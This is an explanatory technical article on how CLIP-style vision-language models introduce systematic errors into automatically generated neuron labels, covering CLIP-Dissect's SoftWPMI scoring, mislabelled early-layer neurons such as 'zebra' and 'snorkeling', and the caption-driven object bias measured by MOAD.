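# How the biases of vision-language models enter the neuron descriptions they write

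## How a vision-language model comes to describe a neuron

Neuron labelling means describing in words what a single unit of a neural network responds to. Researchers use the labels to find out what a trained network has learned and whether it bases its decisions on the right things. Vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, now do much of the labelling for image networks. They can label thousands of neurons without anyone annotating pictures by hand. But they favour the names of objects over those of colours and textures, respond to words printed inside pictures, and have learned little about some kinds of image. A description can therefore be wrong because of the model that wrote it, even when there is nothing unusual about the neuron or the pictures.

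In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) describe a hypothetical chest X-ray network that predicts pneumonia using a neuron labeled "lung opacity". The neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital, so a clinician who relies on the label could choose a harmful treatment.

### Neurons, probe images and top-activating images

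An image network passes a picture through a series of layers, each with many neurons. In a convolutional network, a common kind of image network, a neuron usually means one channel, which is a small filter that the network applies at every position of the picture. This produces a map of numbers, called the neuron's activation, that are high where the picture matches the filter. Most labelling methods average the map into one number per picture.

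To label a neuron, researchers first run a collection of probe images through the target network (the network they want to understand), record the neuron's activation on each image and rank the images by activation. The highest-ranked images are the neuron's top-activating images. If nearly all of them show wheels, "wheel" is a reasonable guess at what the neuron detects.

Network Dissection, an automated method from 2017, named neurons using words supplied by human annotators. It relied on Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures, and gave each neuron the label whose marked regions best overlapped the regions where the neuron was active. The method could not correctly name a neuron that detected something nobody had marked. Vision-language models removed the need for these annotations.

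### How CLIP relates pictures to text

Most of the newer methods use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

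CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, so their inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch CLIP computes the inner product s(i, j) of every picture i with every text j, including all the combinations that do not belong together. It then turns the scores of each picture into probabilities over the texts:

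probability of text j for picture i = exp(s(i, j) / τ) / Σ over all texts n of exp(s(i, n) / τ)

Here τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the best match, and CLIP learns its value during training. The loss for a picture is the negative logarithm of the probability of its true text. CLIP makes the same calculation for each text over all the pictures and averages the two losses. Lowering this loss pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes the others apart, which is why the training is called contrastive. CLIP only has to distinguish the true caption from the other 32,767 in the batch, not reproduce it. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict captions word for word. A much simpler baseline learned to recognise object classes three times faster, and switching that baseline to the contrastive objective made it another four times more efficient.

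The trained model scores how well any text would work as a caption for any picture, so a researcher can try any word as a label. The score does not measure how much of a property the picture contains, so a picture full of stripes can score low with "stripes" if people who post similar pictures usually write about something else.

### Three routes from pictures to words

Some methods start from a list of candidate words, called a concept set, and select the word that best matches the neuron's pictures in CLIP's vector space. CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens both work this way. SemanticLens averages the CLIP vectors of the top-activating images, then compares the average with the words (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*).

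Another method, MILAN, trains a captioner on descriptions that people wrote of 20,000 neurons (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*). Other methods give the pictures to a general generative model without training it for the task. In Describe-and-Dissect (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*), an off-the-shelf captioner describes each picture and a language model condenses the captions into candidate labels.

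Matching against a concept set is still common. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single pass of CLIP similarity as the usual way to name features, and says it takes little computation but tends to miss a concept's boundaries. Newer AI agents generate or edit pictures to test those boundaries, which takes too much computation for a full dictionary of thousands of features. CLIP-Dissect remains a standard baseline. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a new method, in which a language model proposes labels and an image generator illustrates them for the target network. The test measured how well a neuron's activation separates generated pictures of its label from control pictures, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.87 and LINE's scored 0.97.

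### CLIP-Dissect step by step

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes a target network, a set of probe images and a set of concepts as input. The images do not need labels. In most of the paper's experiments, the concepts are the 20,000 most common English words.

The method first runs every probe image through CLIP's image encoder and every concept through its text encoder. Writing I(x) for the vector of picture x and T(t) for the vector of concept t, it fills a matrix P with their inner products:

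P(x, t) = I(x) · T(t)

P has one row per picture and one column per concept. It does not depend on the target network, so the same matrix, including any errors in it, is used for every neuron in every network.

The method next records the activation map of neuron k in the target network for each probe image and averages each map over the picture, which gives a list of N numbers, q(k). This step does not use CLIP. Averaging removes the information about where in the picture the neuron was active, which Oikarinen and Weng name as the method's main limitation.

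The last step compares q(k) with each column of P and selects the concept that fits best. Oikarinen and Weng tested measures of fit on the final layer of ResNet-50, where the right name for each neuron is the name of an object class. Averaged over four sets of probe images, their own measure, SoftWPMI, found the exact name for 77% of the neurons, while the more obvious measure, the cosine between the two lists, found it for 10%. They suspect that the cosine gives too much weight to images on which the neuron is barely active.

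SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information) is easiest to understand through the simpler WPMI. Both begin by turning each row of P into probabilities:

p(t | x) = exp(a · P(x, t)) / Σ over all concepts s of exp(a · P(x, s))

This is the probability that CLIP assigns to concept t when it acts as a classifier and the concept set is the list of possible answers. The constant a sets how sharply the probability concentrates. Since the probabilities for one picture add up to 1, the concepts compete, and whatever "zebra" gains other words lose. WPMI then scores concept t for neuron k as follows:

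WPMI(t, k) = log p(t | B(k)) − λ · log p(t)

B(k) is the set of the neuron's top-activating images (28 in the experiments). The term p(t | B(k)) is the product of p(t | x) over these images and represents the probability that t fits all of them. The term p(t) is the same product averaged over all neurons in the layer, so it measures how well t fits neurons in general. Subtracting its logarithm lowers the scores of words that fit almost anything. The weight λ sets the strength of this correction, and Oikarinen and Weng used 0.6.

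A fixed number of pictures is a crude choice, because some neurons have many good examples among the probe images and others have few. SoftWPMI therefore replaces the yes-or-no membership in B(k) with a degree of membership m(x, k) between 0 and 1:

SoftWPMI(t, k) = Σ over all x of log(1 + m(x, k) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ · log p(t)

If m is 0, the picture contributes log 1, which is 0. If m is 1, it contributes log p(t | x), as in WPMI. In practice m falls linearly from 0.998 for the most activating picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. The term p(t) is again an average over the layer, this time of the softened products, with λ = 1 and a = 10. The softening also keeps one bad picture from ruling out a label. If CLIP gives a label zero probability on a picture, the factor for that picture is still 0.002 if it is the top picture and 0.03 if it is the hundredth.

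### A constructed example

Suppose a neuron detects stripes, and its three top-activating images show a zebra, a striped shirt and a deckchair. The probabilities below are invented. The last column shows what happens if the labeller (the vision-language model that supplies or chooses the words) gives "stripes" half the probability on every image. The table leaves out the correction term for now.

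| Picture | "stripes" | "zebra" | "stripes", halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Striped shirt | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Deckchair | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Product | 0.0075 | 0.003 | 0.0009 |

With the original numbers, the correct label, "stripes", wins. "Zebra" is far ahead on the first picture, but "stripes" is plausible on all three, so its product is larger. After the halving, "zebra" wins by a factor of about three, although neither the neuron nor the pictures have changed.

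The handicap also multiplies with each picture, so a factor of 2 per picture becomes a factor of 8 over three pictures and more than 268 million over the 28 pictures that WPMI uses. Because the error is systematic, it doesn't partly cancel over so many pictures as random errors would.

The correction term can undo some of this. Suppose the labeller multiplies the probability of "stripes" by the same factor h on every picture, and every neuron has n top-activating images. Ignore the fact that the probabilities for each picture would then have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The first term of WPMI changes by n · log h. But the product for every other neuron in the layer shrinks by the same factor, so log p(t) changes by n · log h as well. The net effect on the score is

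(1 − λ) · n · log h

When λ is 1, this is zero and there is no handicap. With λ = 0.6, 28 pictures and a halving for each picture, the handicap still puts "stripes" behind by a factor of about 2,350.

When λ = 1, each product is divided by its average over the layer. Suppose this average is 0.0015 for "stripes" and 0.001 for "zebra". Without any handicap, the ratios are 5 and 3, so "stripes" has the higher ratio. If the labeller halves the value for "stripes" on every picture in the collection, the product and the average both fall to an eighth, and the ratio is still 5.

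Now suppose the halving occurs only in pictures dominated by a recognisable object. All three of the stripe neuron's pictures are like this, so its product again falls to 0.0009. Suppose also that the layer has 64 neurons, and that the others for which "stripes" scores well have flat patterns as their top-activating images. Their products don't change, so the layer average drops only from 0.0015 to about 0.0014. The ratio is now 0.67 for "stripes" and 3 for "zebra", so the neuron gets the wrong label despite the full correction. An average over the layer can correct for a word that scores too low on all pictures, but not for one that scores too low only on the kind of picture that activates this neuron.

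SoftWPMI uses λ = 1, but it does not exactly cancel even a bias that lowers p(t | x) by the same proportion for every image x. Each of its factors is 1 − m + m · p(t | x), so halving p(t | x) does not halve the factor.

### Labeller bias and other causes of wrong labels

Labeller bias is a systematic error in descriptions that comes from the labeller rather than from the neuron or the pictures. One way to look for it is to change only the labeller. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) did this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, using a later method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. They scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new pictures and correlating the predictions with the real values. The average correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.377 with SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, as the labeller, and 0.324 with CLIP.

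So the labeller alone makes a difference, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Another SigLIP model made the predictions, which may have raised the scores of descriptions from the same family. When Oikarinen and Weng used a CLIP model for the predictions instead, the score of the SigLIP descriptions fell to 0.296. Swapping labellers also can't reveal an error that both share.

Unrepresentative probe images can also produce wrong labels. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, with a different set of probe images each time. About half of the neurons received very different names. One was "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. The names came from human annotations, so no vision-language model can have caused the disagreement. CLIP-Dissect's accuracy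 also depended on the probe images in the test on ResNet-50's final layer. It named 95% of the neurons correctly with images from ImageNet, the network's training set, and 46% with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures that includes no dogs or birds.

Using more probe images reduces the error from chance variation in the sample. Yan and colleagues prove that, for several common measures of fit, the gap between a concept's measured fit and its true fit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images. Their proof assumes a finite concept set, images drawn independently from one source, and a given function for the probability that the concept is present in each image. If a labeller supplies that function and sets the probability of stripes too low, adding images makes the wrong answer more stable but doesn't correct it.

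Looking only at the highest activations causes a different kind of error. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss on ImageNet pictures changed. The 100 pictures that activated a neuron most, the number that SoftWPMI uses, accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, while the top half of all the pictures accounted for 77%. Neuron 136 in a late layer responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so a labeller that received only the top pictures would miss the dogs even if it made no mistakes.

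Neuron 136 is also polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Another neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined is active on military ships and aircraft and also on bald eagles. Any one-word label for it leaves something out, whichever model chooses the label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which tests language models, calls the assumption of one concept per neuron flawed. For image networks, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lists methods that allow longer descriptions, such as "cat OR dog" or three parts dog to two parts cat. But polysemantic neurons probably explain few of the changed names in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, because the name from one collection usually fell below Network Dissection's threshold for a match on the other.

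These causes can act together. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but may be labelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. If most of the top-activating images show both a cat and a carton, either label fits them, and a labeller biased towards animals over boxes will wrongly choose "cat".

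## Stripe detectors labelled "zebra": CLIP-Dissect on early layers

Real networks contain neurons like the stripe detector in the constructed example. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the early layers of the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, where neurons mostly respond to colours, edges and simple patterns. The method labelled many of these neurons correctly, but it named others after animals, settings or activities.

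The architecture alone rules out some of these labels. Each activation in conv1, the first layer of a ResNet, depends on a patch of only 7 × 7 pixels, so a conv1 neuron cannot recognise a zebra, even if all its top-activating images show zebras. By the end of layer1, the next group of layers, the patch is 35 × 35 pixels, about one fortieth of the area of a standard 224 × 224 image.

### Wrong and right labels

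For ResNet-152, Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect's labels with human descriptions of the same neurons. They discuss three clear failures, all in conv1. Neuron 28 was labelled "zebra", although it probably detects stripes. Neuron 16 was labelled "underwater", although its concept is probably closer to "blue". Neuron 24 responds to white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect missed entirely. They call this the worst example and explain that the method is not good at focusing on the background. The label "music" for neuron 2 also seems wrong, but neither people nor MILAN found a clear description for that neuron, so it may not have one.

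CLIP-Dissect labelled other neurons "stripes", so the word was available and a gap in the vocabulary can't explain the label "zebra". Such a gap may have contributed to the failure on neuron 24. The concept set contained only single words, so it lacked "white background", though "white" would have been a fair description.

In layer1 of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect labelled four neurons "snorkeling". MILAN, the captioner trained on human descriptions of neurons, described three of them by colour. The table also includes two neurons with labels for patterns or striped animals.

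| Neuron | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | snorkeling | fluorescent blue and green objects |
| 90 | snorkeling | fluorescent green and blue objects |
| 251 | snorkeling | green objects |
| 54 | snorkeling | underwater |
| 147 | zebra | spots of the color white |
| 168 | stripes | horizontal stripes |

Oikarinen and Weng picked these neurons as the most interpretable in the layer, based on scores from either CLIP-Dissect or Network Dissection. So the mistakes extend to neurons that respond to something specific.

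CLIP-Dissect mostly labelled plain colours correctly. It identified the colours of three conv1 neurons and one layer1 neuron in ResNet-152, and its labels for ResNet-50 include green, purple, red, magenta, pink and orange. It also correctly labelled neuron 3 in layer1 of ResNet-152 as responding to text, which MILAN did not. It may succeed with colours because the chosen word has to fit many pictures at once. Green appears on leaves, frogs and painted walls, so no single object name fits them all. But "snorkeling" does fit nearly all the blue-green pictures if those in the collection are mostly of divers and reefs.

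These are selected examples, so they give no error rate. *CoSy* (2024) tested four labelling methods, including CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, on 50 random neurons per layer. All four scored worse in the early layers. They typically produced high-level concepts, possibly because low-level patterns are hard to put into words. The benchmark, which uses generated pictures, is the one on which LINE outscored CLIP-Dissect. It can miss the "zebra" mistake because a stripe detector also responds to generated zebras.

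### Losing the location

Oikarinen and Weng attribute some of the difficulty with low-level concepts to the loss of spatial information. Suppose neuron 24 is active on a photograph of a kettle against a white wall. Its activation map is high everywhere except on the kettle, but CLIP-Dissect reduces the map to a single number, which loses this pattern, and CLIP's vector for the picture mostly reflects the kettle. Other pictures that activate the neuron may show a shoe or a guitar, sharing only the background, which has little influence on CLIP's scores.

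For ResNet-152, Oikarinen and Weng used the maximum of each map instead of the mean, to make the labels comparable with the human descriptions. The mistakes still occurred, so averaging is not the only way to lose the location.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that location matters in early layers. It studies sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a network's activations found by a second network trained to use few directions at a time. Features in early layers seemed uninterpretable at first, but were consistently interpretable at the level of small patches. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when they line up with the grid of patches into which the network divides the picture. A labeller that works from whole pictures has little chance of identifying what this feature detects.

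Oikarinen and Weng also say that CLIP-Dissect fails to separate a concept from the objects that go with it. Marking the active region would help with neuron 24 but hardly with neurons 28 and 16, because a zebra's stripes occupy the same pixels as the zebra, and blue fills the whole frame in many underwater photographs. As in the constructed example, the labeller needs pictures of stripes without zebras and must give "stripes" enough weight on them, which CLIP's bias towards objects makes difficult.

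Such pictures may lie further down the ranking. Oikarinen and Weng sampled pictures from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some of the most interpretable neurons. Colours tended to stay consistent down to the top 5%, while higher-level concepts did not. If neuron 16 detects blue, its ranking should soon include blue things on land. SoftWPMI uses only the top hundred pictures, so it leaves out most of these.

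### When people make the same mistake

The people who described neuron 16 also took it for an underwater detector, which weakens the evidence that the labeller's bias caused the error. If the bluest probe images are mostly underwater photographs, "blue" and "underwater" fit the neuron's top-activating images equally well, and nobody who sees only those images can tell which is right. In that case, the error comes from the probe images, and a better vision-language model would not remove it.

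But ambiguous pictures don't explain why both CLIP-Dissect and the annotators named the setting rather than the colour. People may share some of CLIP's bias towards settings. If so, agreement with human descriptions is weak evidence that a label is unbiased, and a captioner trained on those descriptions, such as MILAN, can learn the same bias. MILAN's label "underwater" for neuron 54 of ResNet-50 may be an example.

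The other cases point more clearly to CLIP-Dissect. MILAN described three of the four "snorkeling" neurons by colour, so such a description was possible. But the two methods differ in more than the labeller, so this comparison does not isolate CLIP's effect. For neuron 28, Oikarinen and Weng mention no human error. In the case of the white backgrounds, they could see what the top-activating images had in common, so the images did contain the answer.

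### Restoring the location with segmentation masks

Network Dissection took account of where a neuron was active by comparing its activation maps with regions that people had marked. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human annotators with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which assigns each pixel a concept from any list the user supplies. The method then searches for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "(cat OR dog) AND brown", whose regions best match those where the neuron is active. It measures the match by dividing the area where the two sets of regions overlap by the total area they cover.

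The method has two advantages for colours and patterns. It can match a neuron to a background, because the background has its own region. It also lets the user put objects, colours and patterns in separate lists. Each pixel gets only one concept from each list, so "zebra" and "stripes" would compete for the same pixels if they were in one list, much as they compete for probability in CLIP-Dissect. If they are in separate lists, the same pixels can get both labels. For a network that classifies birds, La Rosa and Gilpin used lists of species, colours, shapes, body parts and the patterns on those parts.

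The automatic masks worked about as well as human ones on 512 neurons of a scene classifier. For each neuron's highest range of activations, the average overlap was 0.079 with automatic masks and 0.070 with human masks. But the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts in that range, compared with 70% to 91% in the lower ranges. Some differences were harmless, such as "video player" instead of "CD player". Others were errors by the segmentation model, which labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin also found neurons whose pictures shared a visual pattern that was missing from the concept list, so neither kind of mask led to the right description.

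Adding the pattern to the list may not be enough. Most of the segmentation models that La Rosa and Gilpin considered were trained on texts with a fixed form, such as "a photo of a [concept]". This form suits "tree" better than "stripes", and they say it makes the models less effective on patterns. When they tried other wordings, the masks and explanations got worse, probably because the models were trained only on the original wording. They call for segmentation research that covers patterns.

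Segmentation masks therefore restore the location but leave much of the preference for objects in place. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only the last convolutional layers of their networks, so it is unknown whether masks would correct "zebra" or "snorkeling". Cropping pictures to the active region, as FALCON does, is a simpler way to keep the location. FALCON scored below CLIP-Dissect in *CoSy*, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

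### A study that relies on the labels

A few wrong labels matter more when researchers count labels to draw conclusions about whole networks. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to study what vision transformers represent in each layer. Convolutional networks can combine only nearby pixels at first, which pushes them to build complex concepts out of simple ones. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and can combine information from all of them in its first layer. The paper examined whether transformers still build complex concepts out of simple ones.

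They labelled the 768 output neurons of each of the 12 blocks in four transformers. The supervised ViT was trained on labelled pictures, CLIP itself on picture-caption pairs, MAE by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and DINOv2 on unlabelled pictures by another method. The probe images were 113,305 pictures from ImageNet and Broden, and the concept set was again the 20,000 common English words.

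Many neurons have no clear label, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only those whose SoftWPMI score was above the mean for their layer. Oikarinen and Weng had suggested a fixed cutoff of 0.16, based on human ratings. The layer means averaged 0.17 for three of the transformers and 0.21 for DINOv2. About 310 to 330 neurons per layer remained, with 1,450 different labels across all the models. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted these labels into nine categories with the help of two chatbots and checked the results by hand. The labels included 45 colours, 74 textures and materials, 449 objects and machines, and 254 natural elements and organisms. The rest were places, activities, names, abstract words and unknown words.

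Colours were the main category in the first layer of every transformer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects and organisms were most common in the late ones. The early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and this number roughly doubled in later layers. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern.

The mistakes Oikarinen and Weng report would move neurons out of the colour and texture categories, since "zebra" counts as an organism and "snorkeling" presumably as an activity. The true share of colour and texture neurons in the early layers is therefore probably at least as high as the measured share. Because this bias would make simple features look rarer, the finding that transformers start with them is fairly reliable.

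The disappearance of colours is less certain. If s is the true share of neurons in a layer that respond to colours or textures, and r is the fraction of these that the labeller names after something else, then

measured share = s · (1 − r)

If r were the same in every layer, the measured share would fall only if the true share fell. But r probably rises with depth, because the top-activating images of later neurons show more recognisable objects. If s is 60% in every layer but r rises from 10% in the first layer to 90% in the last, the measured share falls from 54% to 6%. The formula also assumes that all errors go in one direction, which is not quite true. Zaigrajew and colleagues show a neuron from a late layer of a vision transformer that CLIP-Dissect labelled "checker". In their test with generated pictures, this label scored 0.72, while LINE's label, "Irish water spaniel", scored 0.89.

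The threshold could add to the undercount. If CLIP gives texture words low probabilities, texture neurons get lower scores and are more likely to fall below the mean. A cutoff at each layer's own mean also tends to keep a similar number of neurons whether the labels are good or bad. This weakens Dorszewski and colleagues' argument that, because every layer keeps a similar number of labelled neurons, less reliable labels can't explain the smaller number of concepts in early layers.

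Other evidence confirms that the features do become more complex. Dorszewski and colleagues scored the five top-activating images of each neuron with ICNet, a network trained on human ratings of visual complexity. Complexity rose from layer to layer in all the models except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped and rose again in the last. This check does not depend on CLIP's labels, but it measures the pictures rather than what the neuron responds to in them. Kim and colleagues tested the features more directly, annotating by hand 6,600 sparse autoencoder features from the supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and also found a progression from colours and lines to objects.

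How far colours and textures fade in later layers may depend on the model. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) uses no neuron labels. It sorts 900 pictures into nine low-level categories, such as warm colours or smooth textures, and measures how often a picture's nearest neighbours in a layer share its category. In early layers, they did so more than 48% of the time for every model. DINOv2 remained strongly sensitive to these features until its late layers, where the neighbours of one example picture all showed outdoor backgrounds, mostly grass of a similar texture. *From Colors to Classes* reports almost no colour neurons in DINOv2's last layer and a very high share of neurons labelled as natural elements and organisms in its late layers. If some of these neurons respond to the colour or texture of grass, a labeller that favours objects could have named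 them after the grass or an animal standing on it. The two results may also be compatible even if the labels are right, since a layer as a whole can be sensitive to texture without having single neurons for it.

The increase in the number of different labels is also hard to interpret. English has far more common words for objects than for colours and simple shapes, which makes early layers look less varied than they are. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons have the label "green", and they may differ in ways that no single word captures. Kim and colleagues found early features for curves at particular angles and for particular positions in the picture, which a list of common words would merge or miss. Mistakes such as "snorkeling" make early layers look more varied, because they add different words where the correct labels would repeat a few colours.

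Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because the labeller was the same for all of them. In MAE's middle layers, almost half of the labelled neurons got texture or material labels, a higher share than in the other transformers. A bias towards objects would tend to hide such a result. The high share of activity labels in CLIP's late layers, about 25%, is more doubtful. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned about activities from captions, but the labeller was also a CLIP model and may match activity words more readily to neurons trained in the same way.

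Dorszewski and colleagues also relabelled three of the transformers after further training on either bird species or blood cells. After training on blood cells, the share of colours and textures rose and the share of objects, organisms and activities fell. After training on birds, the share of colours rose, but the share of natural elements and organisms, the category that includes birds, surprisingly grew only a little. A constant object bias would not produce either shift towards colours.

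## Why CLIP favours the main object in a picture

CLIP learned from captions, and people who write captions usually name the main thing in the picture. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) traced CLIP's object bias to this habit. Other researchers had inferred the bias from CLIP's poor results on attribute tasks, but those tasks may be harder than object tasks, so the paper measured the bias separately from performance.

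### Measuring object bias

Their measure, Matching Object Attribute Distance (MOAD), compares CLIP's vectors for different pictures with each other. For an object such as "car", it takes the average cosine similarity between two pictures that both show a car and subtracts the average similarity between a picture with a car and one without. The larger the difference, the more the presence of a car determines where a picture lies in CLIP's vector space. MOAD averages these differences over all objects, does the same for attributes such as "red", and subtracts the second result from the first:

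MOAD = 1/(2|O|) · Σ over objects o of (sim⁺(o) − sim⁻(o)) − 1/(2|A|) · Σ over attributes a of (sim⁺(a) − sim⁻(a))

Here |O| and |A| are the numbers of objects and attributes. The term sim⁺ is the average similarity between pictures that share a given object or attribute, and sim⁻ is the average similarity between pictures with it and pictures without it. A positive value means a bias towards objects, and a negative value means a bias towards attributes.

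Suppose four pictures show a red car, a blue car, a red cup and a blue cup. The similarity is 0.6 for two pictures with the same object, 0.5 for two with the same colour and 0.2 for two that share neither. For "car", sim⁺ is 0.6. Of the four car–cup pairs, two share a colour and two share nothing, so sim⁻ is 0.35 and the difference is 0.25. The difference is the same for "cup". For "red", sim⁺ is 0.5 and sim⁻ is the average of 0.6 and 0.2, which is 0.4, so the difference is 0.1, as it is for "blue". MOAD is half of 0.25 minus half of 0.1, or 0.075, which is a bias towards objects.

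Schrodi and colleagues calculated MOAD for 98 CLIP-like models, including SigLIP. Most had positive values, which indicate a bias towards objects. Models trained on more than 140 million pictures, including CLIP, were less biased than those trained on fewer, but still tended to favour objects.

### Frequent words and likely words

Schrodi and colleagues counted words in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, and found that attribute words occurred more often than object words. The bias therefore doesn't seem to arise from object words being more common in captions.

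Schrodi and colleagues argue that CLIP favours things that captions are likely to mention when a picture shows them. They call this preference a caption presence bias. "Red" is a common word because many things are red, but someone who posts a photograph of a red car will probably write "car" and may well leave out the colour.

The image encoder has to produce its vector without knowing the caption, so it does best to represent what the caption is likely to mention. A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose every caption of a zebra photograph contains "zebra", but only one in ten also mentions stripes. Let z and s be the text vectors for "zebra" and "stripes", at right angles to each other, and let a caption with both words lie halfway between them. The picture vector with the highest average similarity to these captions points in the direction of their mean:

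0.9 · z + 0.1 · (z + s)/√2 ≈ 0.97 · z + 0.07 · s

The "zebra" part is about 14 times as large as the "stripes" part, although the stripes are visible in every photograph. The ratio would be 2.4 if half the captions mentioned stripes, and 1 if all of them did. The calculation covers only the part of CLIP's loss that pulls matching images and captions together, and treats the text vectors as fixed.

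Whether a caption mentions a pattern also depends on the kind of picture. A shop selling striped cloth will probably mention the stripes, but a tourist captioning a photograph of a zebra probably won't. CLIP would then score "stripes" too low mainly on pictures with a recognisable object, an error that CLIP-Dissect's correction term cannot fix.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain such omissions by the ordinary rules of conversation. People give as much information as the situation calls for and leave out what is obvious, and collecting more captions doesn't change that. They estimate that only 0.1% of LAION captions describe a spatial relation visible in the picture, whereas 3.2% contain the word "black". But they leave colours out of their argument because colours are easier to learn. Black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour,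 so a model can learn "black" from whichever captions mention it. This may be another reason CLIP-Dissect labelled most plain colours correctly.

### Digits with controlled captions

To test their explanation, Schrodi and colleagues created Multi-modal Attributes and Digits (MAD), a dataset in which they controlled what each caption mentioned. Its pictures show handwritten digits that vary in stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption lists the digit and all five attributes in random order. The digit represents the object. The researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch on these image-caption pairs.

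One experiment used five models, each trained on captions that always mentioned one factor, such as colour or thickness, and a second factor chosen at random. The constant factor was different for each model, and every model became biased towards its own. The bias was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, as expected if the bias comes from uncertainty about the caption.

Another experiment separated caption presence from word frequency. Schrodi and colleagues named the digit in every caption but left out attributes often enough to make all the words equally common. Each of the ten digit words occurred in a tenth of the captions. Swelling has only two values, so to make its words equally rare, they left swelling out of four captions in five. MOAD for the picture vectors was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on their length. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.22 when the captions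 listed every attribute as well as the digit. The models still favoured digits then, although each word for swelling was five times as common as each digit word. Caption presence therefore explains much of the bias but not all of it, even in this simple setting.

### Shorter and longer captions for real pictures

In the experiment with real photographs, Schrodi and colleagues measured a different effect. They trained three CLIP models on about nine million pictures from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. One model received full captions, and the other two received a random half or a random quarter of each caption, taken as consecutive words. Shorter captions led to a larger modality gap, which is the separation between the region of CLIP's space that contains picture vectors and the region that contains text vectors. The model with full captions was also clearly better at matching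 pictures to their texts than the one with half captions.

Schrodi and colleagues did not report MOAD for these three models. Their causal evidence on object bias comes from the digits, and the CC12M experiment supports only their claim about the modality gap. That experiment would not have tested object bias cleanly anyway, because cutting captions at random removes both object and attribute words.

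If incomplete captions cause the bias, fuller captions should reduce it, but they can also lower classification accuracy. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on web captions, on longer model-generated captions, and on mixtures of the two. The smaller of their two model sizes averaged 43.4% accuracy over 38 classification tests when trained on web captions, and 27.8% when trained only on the longer ones. The drop may be partly due to the tests' use of short phrases. Training on a mixture with one fifth long captions gave 42.8% accuracy and improved the matching of pictures and texts. Zhao and colleagues did not measure MOAD either.

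### Does the bias matter if attribute scores are good?

Among the 98 models in the survey, those with a stronger object bias were not clearly worse at attribute tasks, which seems to make the bias less worrying. Models that recognised objects well usually recognised attributes well too, so general improvements seem to help with both.

This gives users of neuron labels little reassurance, because the attribute tests left out the competition between attributes and object names that produces wrong labels. On MIT-States, a set of photographs of objects in different states, the models chose from 115 adjectives and no object names. Suppose a model gives a picture of a red car a score of 0.30 for "car", 0.24 for "red" and 0.20 for "blue". It passes the attribute test because "red" beats "blue", and it would still pass if the score for "car" rose to 0.40. A labeller with all three words in its concept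 set chooses "car" in both cases. MOAD does not measure this competition either, since it compares pictures only with other pictures.

Attribute scores were also low to begin with. A standard CLIP model chose the right adjective for 18.7% of the MIT-States pictures. It chose the right object from a list of 245 for 44.7% of them. The true gap may be smaller, because several adjectives can fit a picture but the test accepts only one.

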